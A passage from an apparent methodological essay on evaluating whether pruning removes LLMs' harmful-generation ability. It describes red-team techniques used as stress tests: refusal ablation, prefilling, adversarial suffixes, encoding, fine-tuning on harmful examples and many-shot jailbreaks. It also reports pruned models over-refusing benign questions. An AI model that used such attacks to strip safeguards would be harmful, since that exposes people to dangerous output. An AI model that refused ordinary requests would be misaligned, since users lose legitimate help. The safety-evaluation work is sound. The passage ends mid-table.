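Prefilling makes overrating more likely because the evaluator has already written part of the answer. Suppose a prefill for a recipe names the dish and lists all the ingredients, and the model adds only "mix well and enjoy". A judge that grades the whole text might rate it fairly useful, even though almost everything useful came from the prefill.

To avoid this, Orgad and colleagues gave a judge model the harmful request, the opening and the continuation. They told it that a model had written only the continuation, and asked it to rate how useful the continuation would be to a malicious user beyond what the opening already provided, from 1 (not useful at all) to 10 (very useful). The judge needs the opening because the continuation may start in the middle of a sentence and make no sense alone.

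With this judge, the unpruned models had a median score of 9 after the harmful training and prefilling. The pruned models received more scores between 1 and 4, usually for answers that were coherent but of little practical use.

Orgad and colleagues used the continuation-only judge for these retrained models, while their main results for the combined attack rely on StrongREJECT. It would make sense to apply the continuation-only judge to the combined attack too. The two scales shouldn't be mixed, since a useless answer gets 0 on StrongREJECT and 1 from the judge. An evaluator can convert a judge score s to a 0-to-1 scale with (s − 1)/9, but the result isn't a StrongREJECT score, because the judge measures something different.

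### Checking the judge

A model judge makes errors, so the evaluator should check a sample of its labels against human labels. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, did this for a judge that labelled refusals in 23 languages. The judge agreed with the human labels on 92.5% of 600 answers (kappa 0.787). It mislabelled other answers as refusals more often than it missed refusals.

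If the judge in a pruning study mistakes some degenerate answers for refusals, the evaluator will underestimate both how completely ablation removed refusal and how much pruning damaged the model. A good overall agreement rate doesn't rule this out, because the audited sample may contain little degenerate text. The sample should therefore include answers from both models in every condition.

Errors also have a larger relative effect when usable answers are rare. Suppose a judge misses 10% of usable answers and wrongly accepts 3% of the others. If 70% of the unpruned model's answers are usable, the judge will report about 64%. If only 2% of the pruned model's are, it will report

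0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.047

or 4.7%, more than twice the true share. With 500 answers, that is about 24 that the judge marked as usable, few enough for a person to read them all. Reading them would remove most of the false positives.

Agreement between two automatic judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. Young found a kappa of 0.82 between WildGuard and a second model judge on ablated models, but points out that judges can make the same errors.

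### Coherence makes sense only after refusal is gone

Orgad and colleagues also had a judge rate how coherent the answers to harmful requests were, from 0 for loops and nonsense to 1 for fully coherent text. Under prefilling alone, the scores were:

| Model | Harmfulness, unpruned | Harmfulness, pruned | Coherence, unpruned | Coherence, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
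| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Llama's harmfulness almost disappeared, while its coherence barely changed. It would be easy to conclude that the pruned model still writes well about harmful topics and has only lost the useful details. But a refusal can be perfectly coherent, and pruned models often return to refusing after a prefilled opening. If 65% of the answers were refusals with an average coherence of 0.95, and the rest were mostly loops with an average of 0.20, the overall coherence would be

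0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.69

which is the pruned Llama's score. The same average could also come from a model that never refuses and writes moderately coherent answers throughout.

The coherence of the answers themselves can therefore be measured only once refusals are gone or the evaluator leaves them out of the average. After the denser refusal pruning, without prefilling, the unpruned models scored 0.69 (Llama) and 0.72 (Qwen). Qwen's score is well below the 0.96 measured with refusal intact. Ablation may have damaged its writing, or the earlier score may have been high because so many answers were coherent refusals or warnings. A pruned model's coherence under the combined attack should be compared with that of the unpruned model under the same attack, not with 0.96.

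Orgad and colleagues don't give a coherence score for the combined attack. In the four pairs of answers they print, both pruned Qwen answers are a repeated letter, while one pruned Llama answer is a short fragment and the other is the loop described above. They say such text is common but don't count it. The claim that ability was lost rests on the low StrongREJECT scores, which are strong evidence. It is unclear how much of that loss is degenerate text and how much is vague or off-topic writing.

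### Readable answers that don't help

Even an unpruned model gives some answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. In Young's November 2026 study, WildGuard labelled 32.3% of the main ablated models' answers to harmful prompts as refusals. A second classifier judged 75.1% of the remaining answers harmful. The share that was neither is

(1 − 0.323) × (1 − 0.751) ≈ 0.169

or about 17% of all answers. Very few of these can have been loops or empty text, since Young's check found at most 0.6% degenerate answers in any of the models. Some were probably vague, hedged or harmless answers to milder prompts, and some may have been classifier errors. Many answers also stopped at the 512-token limit, but that may not explain much. When Young had the classifier read only the first 256 tokens, the share it judged harmful fell by just 1.6 percentage points on average.

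None of these models had lost the weights used to generate harmful text. So if 17% of a pruned model's answers were readable but harmless, an evaluator couldn't attribute them to pruning without knowing the percentage for the unpruned model.

Other work suggests that getting a model to comply doesn't guarantee a good answer. Young cites an experiment in which removing a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. He also cites a study of models trained to refuse harmless topics, where jailbreaks restored answers but cut their accuracy by up to 92%. Harmless topics suit this kind of test because the evaluator can mark answers as right or wrong without relying on a harmfulness score.

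The same problem arises with AI agents. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight phone-operating agents at moments when the next action could be risky, such as on a payment screen. They sorted each response into a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of 684 cases, so a measure that only checks for unsafe actions would rate it harmless in 90.5%. But it took the safe action in just 19.0%. In the other 71.5%, it did nothing useful, for example by tapping an irrelevant part of the screen.

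Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots that several agents relied on, which made the agents less capable but no more careful. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, while failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. A pruned model that writes nonsense would also look safer because it is less capable.

They also calculated how often each agent chose safely when it took a relevant action. On 102 harder cases, AutoGLM 9B took no relevant action, so this share was undefined. The u in the formula has the same limitation. If nearly all of a pruned model's answers are refusals or degenerate, u is based on only a few answers, and the evaluator should report how many.

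### The benign arm

To check whether a loss is selective, the evaluator needs a benign arm, a set of harmless requests that go through the same treatment as the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues show how much a test can miss without one. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, and measured how often models refused them in plain and encoded form:

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
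|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |

Both models look very safe on encoded harmful requests, Llama slightly more so. But Llama refuses encoded harmless requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depend on whether the request is harmful, while Qwen's still do.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues took the instructions that had explained the encoding in the encoded prompts and put them around ordinary text. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, so most of the effect on Llama came from the instructions. Qwen's refusals hardly changed.

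A pruning study should test its interventions separately in the same way. If the pruned model's benign answers become degenerate under the combined attack, the evaluator should run the benign requests with refusal ablation alone and with prefilling alone. Otherwise, the evaluator could blame pruning for damage caused by the ablation or by an awkward prefilled opening.

The harmless requests should also be close in topic and form to the harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues tested this with harmless questions about financial advice, a subject where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. They generated the questions from a few hand-picked examples.

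| Model | Long answers, before | Long answers, after | Refusals, before | Refusals, after | Apologies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 45.9% |

The pruned Llama refused 70.1% of these harmless questions, a severe loss that the standard benchmarks had not revealed. The Qwen models began many answers with an apology but usually went on to answer the question. Phrase matching that treats "I'm sorry" as a sign of refusal would have counted those answers as refusals and made Qwen2.5-14B look about as badly affected as Llama.

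These figures come from models that could still refuse, so they don't show whether Llama can still write financial advice. Refusal ablation would help settle this, since Young found that it significantly reduced over-refusal in 41 of 42 models. If Llama gave useful financial answers after ablation, the problem would be over-refusal. If it repeated itself or gave only empty generalities, pruning would have damaged a harmless ability as well.

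The benign arm needs a judge that rates whether an answer helps with the request. A harm classifier is unsuitable, and can be badly wrong on harmless requests. The yes-or-no jailbreak judge that Zhang and colleagues tried flagged 61% to 70% of answers to plain harmless prompts as successful jailbreaks, because it was mostly detecting whether the model had answered at all. The harm scorer is still worth running on the benign arm as a check, because every successful attack it flags there is an error.

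## Comparing results with refusal present and refusal removed

After sorting and scoring the answers, the evaluator can compare how much pruning reduced harmfulness under prefilling alone, where the model can still refuse, and under prefilling combined with refusal ablation, where it mostly can't. If the reduction is about the same in both, extra refusals are unlikely to explain it. If the reduction is smaller with ablation, extra refusals probably caused much of it.

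Orgad and colleagues made this comparison on seven instruction-tuned models. They pruned each one at a range of settings and reported the largest reduction they found within a utility budget, which is the largest loss of benign performance they allowed. With a budget of 0.10, trivia accuracy could fall by up to ten percentage points, for example from 0.69 to 0.59. The reduction is

R = 1 − H_pruned / H_unpruned

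where both scores come from the same attack. These are the results at that budget, with the refusal rates measured under prefilling:

| Model | Refusals before pruning | Refusals after pruning | Reduction, prefilling | Reduction, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 60% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 99% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87% | 88% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
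| Mistral-7B | 40% | 82% | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 46% | 96% | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference optimisation | 79% | 99% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 87% | 98% | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Under prefilling alone, pruning seems to have worked on all seven models, but two score much higher under the combined attack. Pruned Mistral-7B goes from about 0.07 to 0.40, and the first OLMo model goes from about 0.10 to 0.37. Both can still write a good deal of harmful text once they stop refusing. The other five stay at or below about 0.05 in both conditions.

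The Mistral result fits what Si and colleagues found when they pruned a Mistral-7B model by a different method. In their data, the rise in refusals alone could account for nearly 90% of the drop in unsafe answers.

Each percentage is the best result in its own condition, so the two figures in a row may come from different pruning settings. A large drop between the two figures is therefore more convincing than a pair of high figures. No setting within the budget lowered the first OLMo model's score by more than 38.5% under the combined attack. If Orgad and colleagues searched the same settings in both conditions, that limit also applies to the setting that achieved 82.4% under prefilling. For Llama, the 97.0% and the 94.9% may have come from different settings, and the figures don't show how either setting did in the other condition. An evaluator should pick one pruned model and report its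 results in both conditions.

### How much the refusal rates predict

The formula for the harmfulness score gives a rough prediction from the refusal rates. If pruning changed only the refusal rate, from r to r′, the score would fall by

1 − (1 − r′)/(1 − r)

In the first OLMo model, refusals alone could have produced a reduction of 1 − 0.04/0.54, or about 93%. The measured reduction under prefilling was 82.4%, so refusals could have produced all of it. In Mistral-7B, refusals alone could have produced a reduction of about 70%, less than the 90.4% that Orgad and colleagues measured.

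The predicted reduction is much lower for two of the models that kept their reduction under the combined attack. It is about 38% for Llama-3.1-8B and 8% for Qwen2.5-32B, while the actual reduction was more than 90% for both. Even without the combined attack results, this gap suggests that something other than refusal had changed.

For the other three models, the prediction is between 85% and 95%, close to what Orgad and colleagues observed. More refusal could therefore explain nearly the whole reduction under prefilling in the OLMo model both before and after preference optimisation, so only the combined attack shows a difference between the two versions.

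Errors in the keyword search, which also counts warnings as refusals, affect these predictions. They change the predictions most when almost every answer counts as a refusal. For Qwen2.5-14B, an error of two percentage points in the refusal rate after pruning would change the predicted reduction from 92% to 77%.

Orgad and colleagues also found a linear correlation of 0.656 between the rise in refusals and the reduction in harmfulness under prefilling. They pooled models with and without instruction tuning, each at several utility budgets. They take this as evidence that separability is closely related to what a model has learned about refusing, but note that increased refusal doesn't fully account for separability.

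The correlation depends heavily on which models are pooled. At the 0.10 budget alone, the published figures for all 14 models again give a correlation of about 0.66, but it is about 0.77 among the seven models without instruction tuning and about −0.80 among the seven instruction-tuned ones. The negative value is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that already refuses 87% of requests can't refuse many more. Seven models are also too few for a precise estimate. But an evaluator clearly can't use the overall correlation to determine how much of the reduction in a particular instruction-tuned model came from refusal.

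### The two-stage account

The three OLMo models in the table are successive versions of one model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the model on example answers. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In reinforcement learning, they then reward the model for answers that score well.

Orgad and colleagues propose that alignment training separates harmful generation from other abilities in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first installs refusal. Pruning a model at this stage mostly strengthens refusal and leaves much of the harmful ability in place, which would explain the fall from 82.4% to 38.5%. Later training, possibly the preference stage, concentrates harmful generation in a small set of weights that pruning can remove without much damage to other abilities, which would explain why the reduction holds up after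 preference optimisation. The reduction changes little after reinforcement learning, which Orgad and colleagues note involved no further training to refuse.

They also tested three earlier OLMo checkpoints, saved before any instruction tuning, under prefilling only:

| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Refusals before pruning | Refusals after pruning | Reduction, prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial pretraining | 33% | 8% | 47.1% |
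| After further pretraining (mid-training) | 45% | 13% | 54.7% |
| After training on long texts | 50% | 50% | 77.6% |

The long-text checkpoint doesn't fit the two-stage account well. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 77.6% with no net rise in refusals, so refusal doesn't obviously explain the reduction. Yet after supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 38.5% with refusal removed. Taken at face value, these results mean that harmful generation was easier to separate before supervised fine-tuning than after it. But pruning could have changed which requests the model refuses without raising the overall refusal rate, and half of this checkpoint's answers contained refusals or warnings even before pruning. Running the combined attack on this checkpoint would help show whether refusal explains the reduction.

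One sequence of checkpoints can't establish why harmful generation became more separable. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of preference optimisation, the training data, the objective and the total amount of training all changed, and any of these could have been the cause. The checkpoints also come from a single training run, and a second run might follow a different course. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the cause needs a more controlled study.

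Such a study could train three copies of the model from the same supervised checkpoint. The first would get preference training that includes harmful requests, the second would get preference training on harmless requests only, and the third would get more supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps. If only the first copy became separable under the combined attack, preferences about harmful requests would be the likely cause. If all three did, extra training of any kind might be enough. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the result varies by chance.

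Mistral-7B's results are consistent with the two-stage account, since the model had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training. But it differs from Llama and Qwen in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of safety training.

Leftover refusal could also explain this pattern. The later OLMo models refuse more than the first one, and they may also keep more of their refusals after ablation and pruning. This would lower their scores under the combined attack even if the harmful ability had survived. The pruned model after preference optimisation scores about 0.04 under this attack. If it still refused 60% of requests, its score without refusal could be as high as 0.64, the same as the unpruned model's. Measuring each pruned model's refusal rate under the combined attack would distinguish the two explanations.

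### The OLMo contrast depends on the budget

The difference between the OLMo stages is very large at a budget of 0.10, but not at every budget. In an earlier version of their paper, Orgad and colleagues set the budget as a share of each model's original trivia accuracy. For the OLMo models, with original accuracies of 0.43 to 0.45, a 10% loss is only about 0.044 points. The table combines the two versions and gives the reductions under the combined attack:

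| Loss of trivia accuracy allowed | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the original (about 0.044) | 29.2% | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| 0.05 | 38.5% | 83.1% | 72.8% |
| 0.10 | 38.5% | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.20 | 55.1% | 97.9% | 97.8% |

At the tightest budget, all three stages look about equally hard to separate. The reduction after preference optimisation rises from 36.6% to 83.1% when the budget grows by about 0.006, or six trivia questions in a thousand. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.44 over 1,000 questions is about 0.016, so a difference of 0.006 could easily be noise. Comparing a model with itself on the same questions removes some of that noise, but probably not enough for the exact budget at which the reduction rises to be meaningful.

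The two versions of the paper also don't quite match. The earlier one reports a 40.2% reduction for the supervised model at a 20% relative loss (about 0.086 points), while the later one reports 38.5% at the looser budget of 0.10. If the runs and calculations were identical, a looser budget could not give a smaller maximum reduction.

The contrast is still credible at a budget of 0.10, where the later models lose nearly all of their harmfulness score in both versions and the supervised one doesn't. But 0.10 is nearly a quarter of the OLMo models' original accuracy, compared with about a seventh of Llama's. The OLMo result therefore shows that harmful generation became separable only with a moderate loss of utility. Llama and the two Qwen models are less sensitive to the choice of budget. At 0.05, their harmfulness scores still fall by 82.3%, 95.2% and 90.8% under the combined attack.

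Such a comparison should include the whole curve of harmfulness against utility, or at least results at several budgets, because a single budget can make two models look alike or completely different.

### Smaller reductions on held-out requests

All the reductions so far were measured on 100 validation requests from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests used to choose which weights to prune. Orgad and colleagues used them partly because failure on such familiar requests is especially informative. If pruning can't remove the first OLMo model's ability on these requests, it is unlikely to do better on others. The successes are less impressive for the same reason, since AdvBench requests are the easiest case for the method.

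Pruning worked less well on HEx-PHI, the separate set of requests. Under the combined attack, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 48%, from 0.67 to 0.35. For the Qwen models, the unpruned versions' scores after refusal ablation alone can serve as rough baselines. This is probably reasonable because adding a prefilled opening barely changed Llama's score on these requests.

| Model | Reduction on AdvBench, 0.05 budget | Unpruned score on HEx-PHI | Pruned score on HEx-PHI | Reduction on HEx-PHI |
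|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% | 0.67 | 0.35 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.2% | about 0.67 | 0.13 | about 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.8% | about 0.66 | 0.46 | about 30% |

The baseline for Qwen2.5-32B could be too low. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the harmful-generation weights in only the first half of that model's layers, it scored 0.73 under the combined attack. With 0.73 as the baseline, the reduction would be 37%, still far below the 90.8% on AdvBench.

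Sampling error can't account for gaps this large. The HEx-PHI test has 150 requests, so each Llama score has a standard error of at most about 0.04. The 95% interval for the fall from 0.67 to 0.35 is roughly 0.21 to 0.43, a reduction of about 32% to 64%.

The two tests differ in more than their requests, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how well pruning generalises. Orgad and colleagues also chose the pruning settings differently for each. The AdvBench figures are the largest reductions within a budget for lost trivia accuracy. For HEx-PHI they used the settings from their main experiments, chosen to keep trivia accuracy high once harmfulness was low enough. Those settings lowered trivia accuracy by about 0.04 for Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, so the table uses the 0.05 budget instead of 0.10. The comparison is still uneven, because another setting within that budget might have done better on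 HEx-PHI.

The prefilled openings also differed. Orgad and colleagues took the openings for the AdvBench validation requests from a version of the model with refusal ablated, and used openings written by other researchers for HEx-PHI. An opening that suits the request better could lead a pruned model to produce more harmful text, though it would also tend to raise the unpruned model's score. Testing the same pruned model on both sets of requests, with openings from the same source, would show how much of the gap comes from the requests themselves.

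Until someone does that, the HEx-PHI results are a better guide than the AdvBench results to what pruning achieves on new requests. They still show a real loss of harmful generation in Llama and a large one in Qwen2.5-14B, but they don't support the impression from AdvBench alone that pruning removes nearly all of it.

They also weaken the OLMo comparison, which rests on AdvBench. If the 94.1% reduction after preference optimisation shrank on new requests as much as Llama's did, it might fall to around 50%. The supervised model's 38.5% reduction would probably shrink too, but the difference between the two stages could be much smaller.

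### Do the two edits together break the model?

The combined attack edits a model that pruning has already edited, so a low harmfulness score might mean that the two edits together damaged the model's writing in general. The utility budget doesn't rule this out, because Orgad and colleagues measured trivia accuracy before refusal ablation and harmfulness after it.

Simple addition gives an idea of what to expect on trivia. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.68 unedited, 0.64 after pruning the harmful-generation weights and 0.63 after the denser refusal pruning. If the losses add up, the model with both edits should score about

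0.64 + 0.63 − 0.68 = 0.59

For Qwen2.5-14B, the same sum gives 0.60. A measured score near these values would suggest that the edits don't interact much on trivia, while a score of 0.30 would suggest that the combination had damaged the model. Even if the losses only add up, a pruned model that has already lost the full 0.10 allowed would lose about 0.15 in total after refusal ablation.

The objection is worth taking seriously. At a seminar in February 2026, while the work was still in progress, Orgad (2026) said that the team had removed as much refusal as it could, but couldn't remove enough "without hurting the model completely". Refusal ablation had evidently come close to causing general damage to the model.

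Refusal ablation can also change behaviour that is not obviously related to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) used 21,600 decisions under uncertainty to show that deleting the refusal direction changed how models from several families made these decisions. Fafuła didn't prune harmful-generation weights, so the result doesn't show whether these side effects are worse in a pruned model.

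The random-pruning control addresses part of the objection. Randomly pruned models stayed as harmful as unpruned ones under the combined attack too, so refusal ablation doesn't leave these models so fragile that losing any small set of weights breaks them. But most randomly chosen weights do very little, so the control doesn't test what happens when a model loses important weights and then loses its refusal weights too.

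Their other control, which deleted the next-ranked weights, is more useful because those weights do matter. In Llama, deleting them hurt instruction following more than deleting the top-ranked weights did, yet the resulting model gave more harmful help after refusal ablation and prefilling. If general damage were the main reason for low scores, the model with worse instruction following should have scored lower.

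The results for Mistral-7B and the first OLMo model are also evidence against general damage. They still scored about 0.40 and 0.37 after both edits, so the combination doesn't always break a model. But these two models may have had fewer refusal weights deleted. Orgad and colleagues chose the strength of refusal ablation that produced the highest harmfulness score on validation requests, and a model with less safety training might need fewer deletions to reach its highest score. The number of refusal weights deleted from each model would show whether this was so.

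A further experiment, in which they pruned the harmful-generation weights in only half of a model's layers, gives mixed evidence. These are the HEx-PHI scores under the combined attack:

| Harmful-generation weights pruned | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Second half of the layers | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| All layers | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

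In Qwen2.5-14B with refusal ablated, pruning either half had little effect, but pruning both cut the score to 0.13. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the weights behind harmful generation are spread across many layers, and each half may partly make up for the loss of the other. Accumulated damage could also produce these scores if the model keeps working until it has lost too much and then fails suddenly. In either case, the effects of separate deletions don't add up, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the effects of pruning and refusal ablation do.

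The controls make it unlikely that general breakage explains the whole result, particularly in Llama. It could still explain part of the result, and the controls leave more doubt about Qwen2.5-14B. During the seminar, Orgad agreed with a listener that the text became incoherent only for harmful requests. If benign scores for the models with both edits confirmed this, general breakage would be a much less plausible explanation.

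The missing measurement requires four versions of each model: unedited, pruned, refusal-ablated, and both pruned and refusal-ablated. All four must be run on the same benign tests, including long answers with prefilled openings. Orgad has published pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen models on Hugging Face, so other researchers can run the tests without repeating the pruning. The same page lists a second pruned version of Qwen2.5-14B, so anyone testing that model should record which version they used.

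### Choosing refusal weights before or after pruning

Refusal ablation deletes the weights that support a model's refusals, but pruning may change which weights matter most for refusal. The earlier version of the paper describes generating refusals from "the model" and scoring the weights on them, where "the model" could mean either the original or the pruned one. In that version, Orgad and colleagues promised to release their code, which should resolve the ambiguity.

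The evaluator can find the refusal weights in the original model and delete the same ones from both models, which makes the comparison simple. But the pruned model refuses more, and it may rely on weights that mattered less before pruning. Ablation would then miss some of its refusals, which would lower its score and lead the evaluator to overestimate the loss of harmful ability.

Finding the refusal weights again in the pruned model should remove more of its refusals. But the two models would then get different edits, and the pruned model's edit might be larger or more damaging. A low score would be less likely to come from leftover refusal and more likely to come from general damage.

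An evaluator can run the test both ways and report the remaining refusal rate, the number of deleted weights and the score on benign requests for each version. If the pruned model scores low on harmfulness in both versions, rarely refuses and still answers benign requests well, the choice of version doesn't matter. If the harmfulness scores differ, the higher one is the better estimate of what the model can still do, as long as a person has confirmed that the answers in that version are usable.

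### Adversarial suffixes, translation and encoding

Attackers can also get around refusal without editing the model. They can add an adversarial suffix, a string of text that a computer search has optimised to make the model comply, or they can translate the request into another language or encode it. Low scores under these attacks are evidence that a pruned model resists them, but they can't show on their own that it has lost the ability to write harmful text.

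The main difficulty is that several things have to go right for the attack to produce a usable answer. The model must not refuse, it must understand the altered request, and it must be able to write the answer. Suppose an unpruned model does these with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of a usable answer is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

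If pruning makes the model refuse more and the first probability falls to 0.1, the chance becomes 0.048. If pruning leaves refusal alone but reduces the model's ability to write the answer from 0.8 to 0.16, the chance is also 0.048. The attack therefore gives the same result whether the model refuses more or has lost most of its ability.

Yu, Do and colleagues found in 2025 that adversarial attacks on language models share a mechanism. They suppress what the paper calls the refusal feature, the direction in the activations that Arditi and colleagues removed. An adversarial suffix is therefore an indirect form of refusal ablation, and it may be too weak for a model that pruning has made more likely to refuse. Yu and colleagues also found that directly removing the feature approximates the worst case for a model's safety, which is a good reason to give refusal ablation with prefilling more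 weight than suffixes when their results differ.

With suffixes, the Qwen models that Orgad and colleagues tested gave off-topic answers that scored below 0.05 even before pruning, which leaves almost no room for a drop. If the evaluator searched for a suffix using the unpruned model, that suffix may also fail on the pruned one simply because the two models process it differently. A fair test would optimise a separate suffix for each model with the same amount of computing.

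Translating or encoding a request raises more concern about whether the model understands it. A model that reads a language poorly may give a vague or irrelevant answer, and the automatic grader may be less accurate in that language too. Encoded text can also trigger refusals that have nothing to do with harm, as it did in the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B that Zhang and colleagues tested. A pruned Llama that scored close to zero on encoded harmful requests might well have done so before pruning too.

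These tests are more informative if the evaluator first ablates refusal in both models and then sends harmful and harmless requests in the same altered form. If the pruned model answers the harmless requests well but fails on the harmful ones, while the unpruned model answers both, then neither refusal nor poor understanding is likely to explain the failure.

A high score is much easier to interpret than a low one. If a pruned model gives detailed, usable answers to translated requests, it still has at least some of the ability to produce harmful text, even if it scores low under the combined attack.

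## Whether the ability is lost or only harder to reach

A model that gives no usable harmful answers after refusal ablation and prefilling may still have the ability to write them. Brief retraining or a different kind of prompt might bring those answers back. If so, pruning made the ability harder to reach without destroying it.

### Three claims about a pruned model

The narrowest claim is that the pruned model doesn't give harmful answers under a particular attack. To support it, the evaluator only has to run that attack on the original and pruned models and check the answers. The result may not hold for other attacks. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that simple changes to the prompt defeated some methods of machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge.

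A bolder claim is that nobody can easily get harmful answers from the model. To test it, an evaluator needs to state a limit on effort, such as a number of training examples or hours of computing, and try a variety of attacks within it. One successful attack refutes the claim, but failed attacks support it only to the extent that the evaluator searched widely.

The strongest claim is that the model lacks the knowledge. Even many failed attacks are weak evidence for this, because the model may hold information that none of them elicits. The evaluator also needs to test whether the pruned model learns the information any faster than a model that never had it.

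A survey of unlearning, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), similarly distinguishes models that have only stopped producing certain outputs, models whose knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable, and models with no trace of the knowledge in their outputs or internal representations. It describes producing the last kind as an open challenge for large language models.

The combined attack can support the claim that a pruned model resists a particular attack. It supports this claim more usefully than most attacks do, because refusal no longer easily explains a low score. It also provides some evidence about resistance to attacks that need few resources, since ablation and prefilling are both attacks of this kind. But it can't show that the knowledge is gone, and Orgad and colleagues don't use it that way. They conclude that pruning disrupts how the model writes harmful answers and leaves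 much of the underlying knowledge in place.

### Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples

Their main evidence comes from fine-tuning the original and pruned models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers, then testing them on HEx-PHI. The fine-tuning largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers, so anyone able to run a small training job can undo most of the effect of pruning.

The result is also evidence that the knowledge survived. Thirty answers can hardly contain the details needed for 150 other requests on topics such as malware, physical harm and privacy violations, so most of what the retrained models wrote must have come from their earlier training. Checking that none of the 30 answers contained information useful for the test requests would strengthen this inference.

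A judge rated the pruned models' answers as less useful than those of the original models given the same training, so the recovery was incomplete. Pruning may have destroyed some of the details, or 30 examples may be enough to restore the form of a harmful answer but not all of its content. An evaluator could test this by training on more examples that contain none of the tested details. If the scores rose to the original model's level, the pruned model had kept the details. If they levelled off lower, pruning probably did some lasting damage, either to the knowledge or to the model's ability to write it down.

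Fine-tuning can also move the deleted weights away from zero. An evaluator could test whether the model can produce harmful answers without those weights by holding them at zero during training and checking whether the answers return.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

A pruned model can also become more harmful without anyone intending it. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them plain HEx-PHI requests with no further attack. The scores before fine-tuning come from the untranslated English requests in their translation experiment.

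| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Pruned, before | Pruned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

After fine-tuning, the pruned Llama still scored 88.0% lower than the original. The gap was 59.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and only 31.8% for Qwen2.5-32B.

The harmfulness score rose much less in the pruned Llama model than in the original, by 0.032 compared with 0.274. In Qwen2.5-32B, it rose slightly more in the pruned model, by 0.140 compared with 0.129, so the paper's description of the increase as significantly smaller in the pruned models isn't true there. The pruned Qwen model ended up with a lower score only because it started lower. A company that adapted it to an ordinary task could lose much of the benefit of pruning without noticing.

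Even so, 0.153 is well below the 0.46 that the same pruned model scored under the combined attack, so harmless fine-tuning didn't reveal any ability that the combined attack had missed. It may only have weakened refusal. Running the combined attack on the fine-tuned models would show whether the fine-tuning also restored the ability to write harmful answers.

A different harmless dataset might have restored more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied which harmless data bring back material that a model has unlearned. An earlier benchmark had suggested that data on the same topic worked best, but its datasets differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. Recovery also often peaked partway through training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest score during training, most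 of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the books.

The form of the training sentences mattered more. In one experiment, Yoon and colleagues made a model unlearn facts about ten invented authors and then tried to recover the authors' names. Training on other facts about the same authors helped little, but training on identically worded questions about the names of different authors worked much better and, with one unlearning method, fully restored the unlearned names.

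Harmless instructions and their answers often have the same form as harmful ones, such as a request for a method followed by numbered steps. An evaluator should therefore try several harmless datasets, including some that closely match the harmful requests in form, and test at intervals during training. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the evaluator should use the same schedule for both models and confirm each model's highest score on new requests.

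### Many examples in the prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't change any weights, so any ability it brings out must already be in the pruned model or come from the prompt. Orgad and colleagues tested it on 400 HarmBench requests, with up to 256 invented exchanges before each. They tried each request three times and kept the highest StrongREJECT score, which raises the averages somewhat for all models.

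| Examples in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned | Qwen2.5-32B, pruned |
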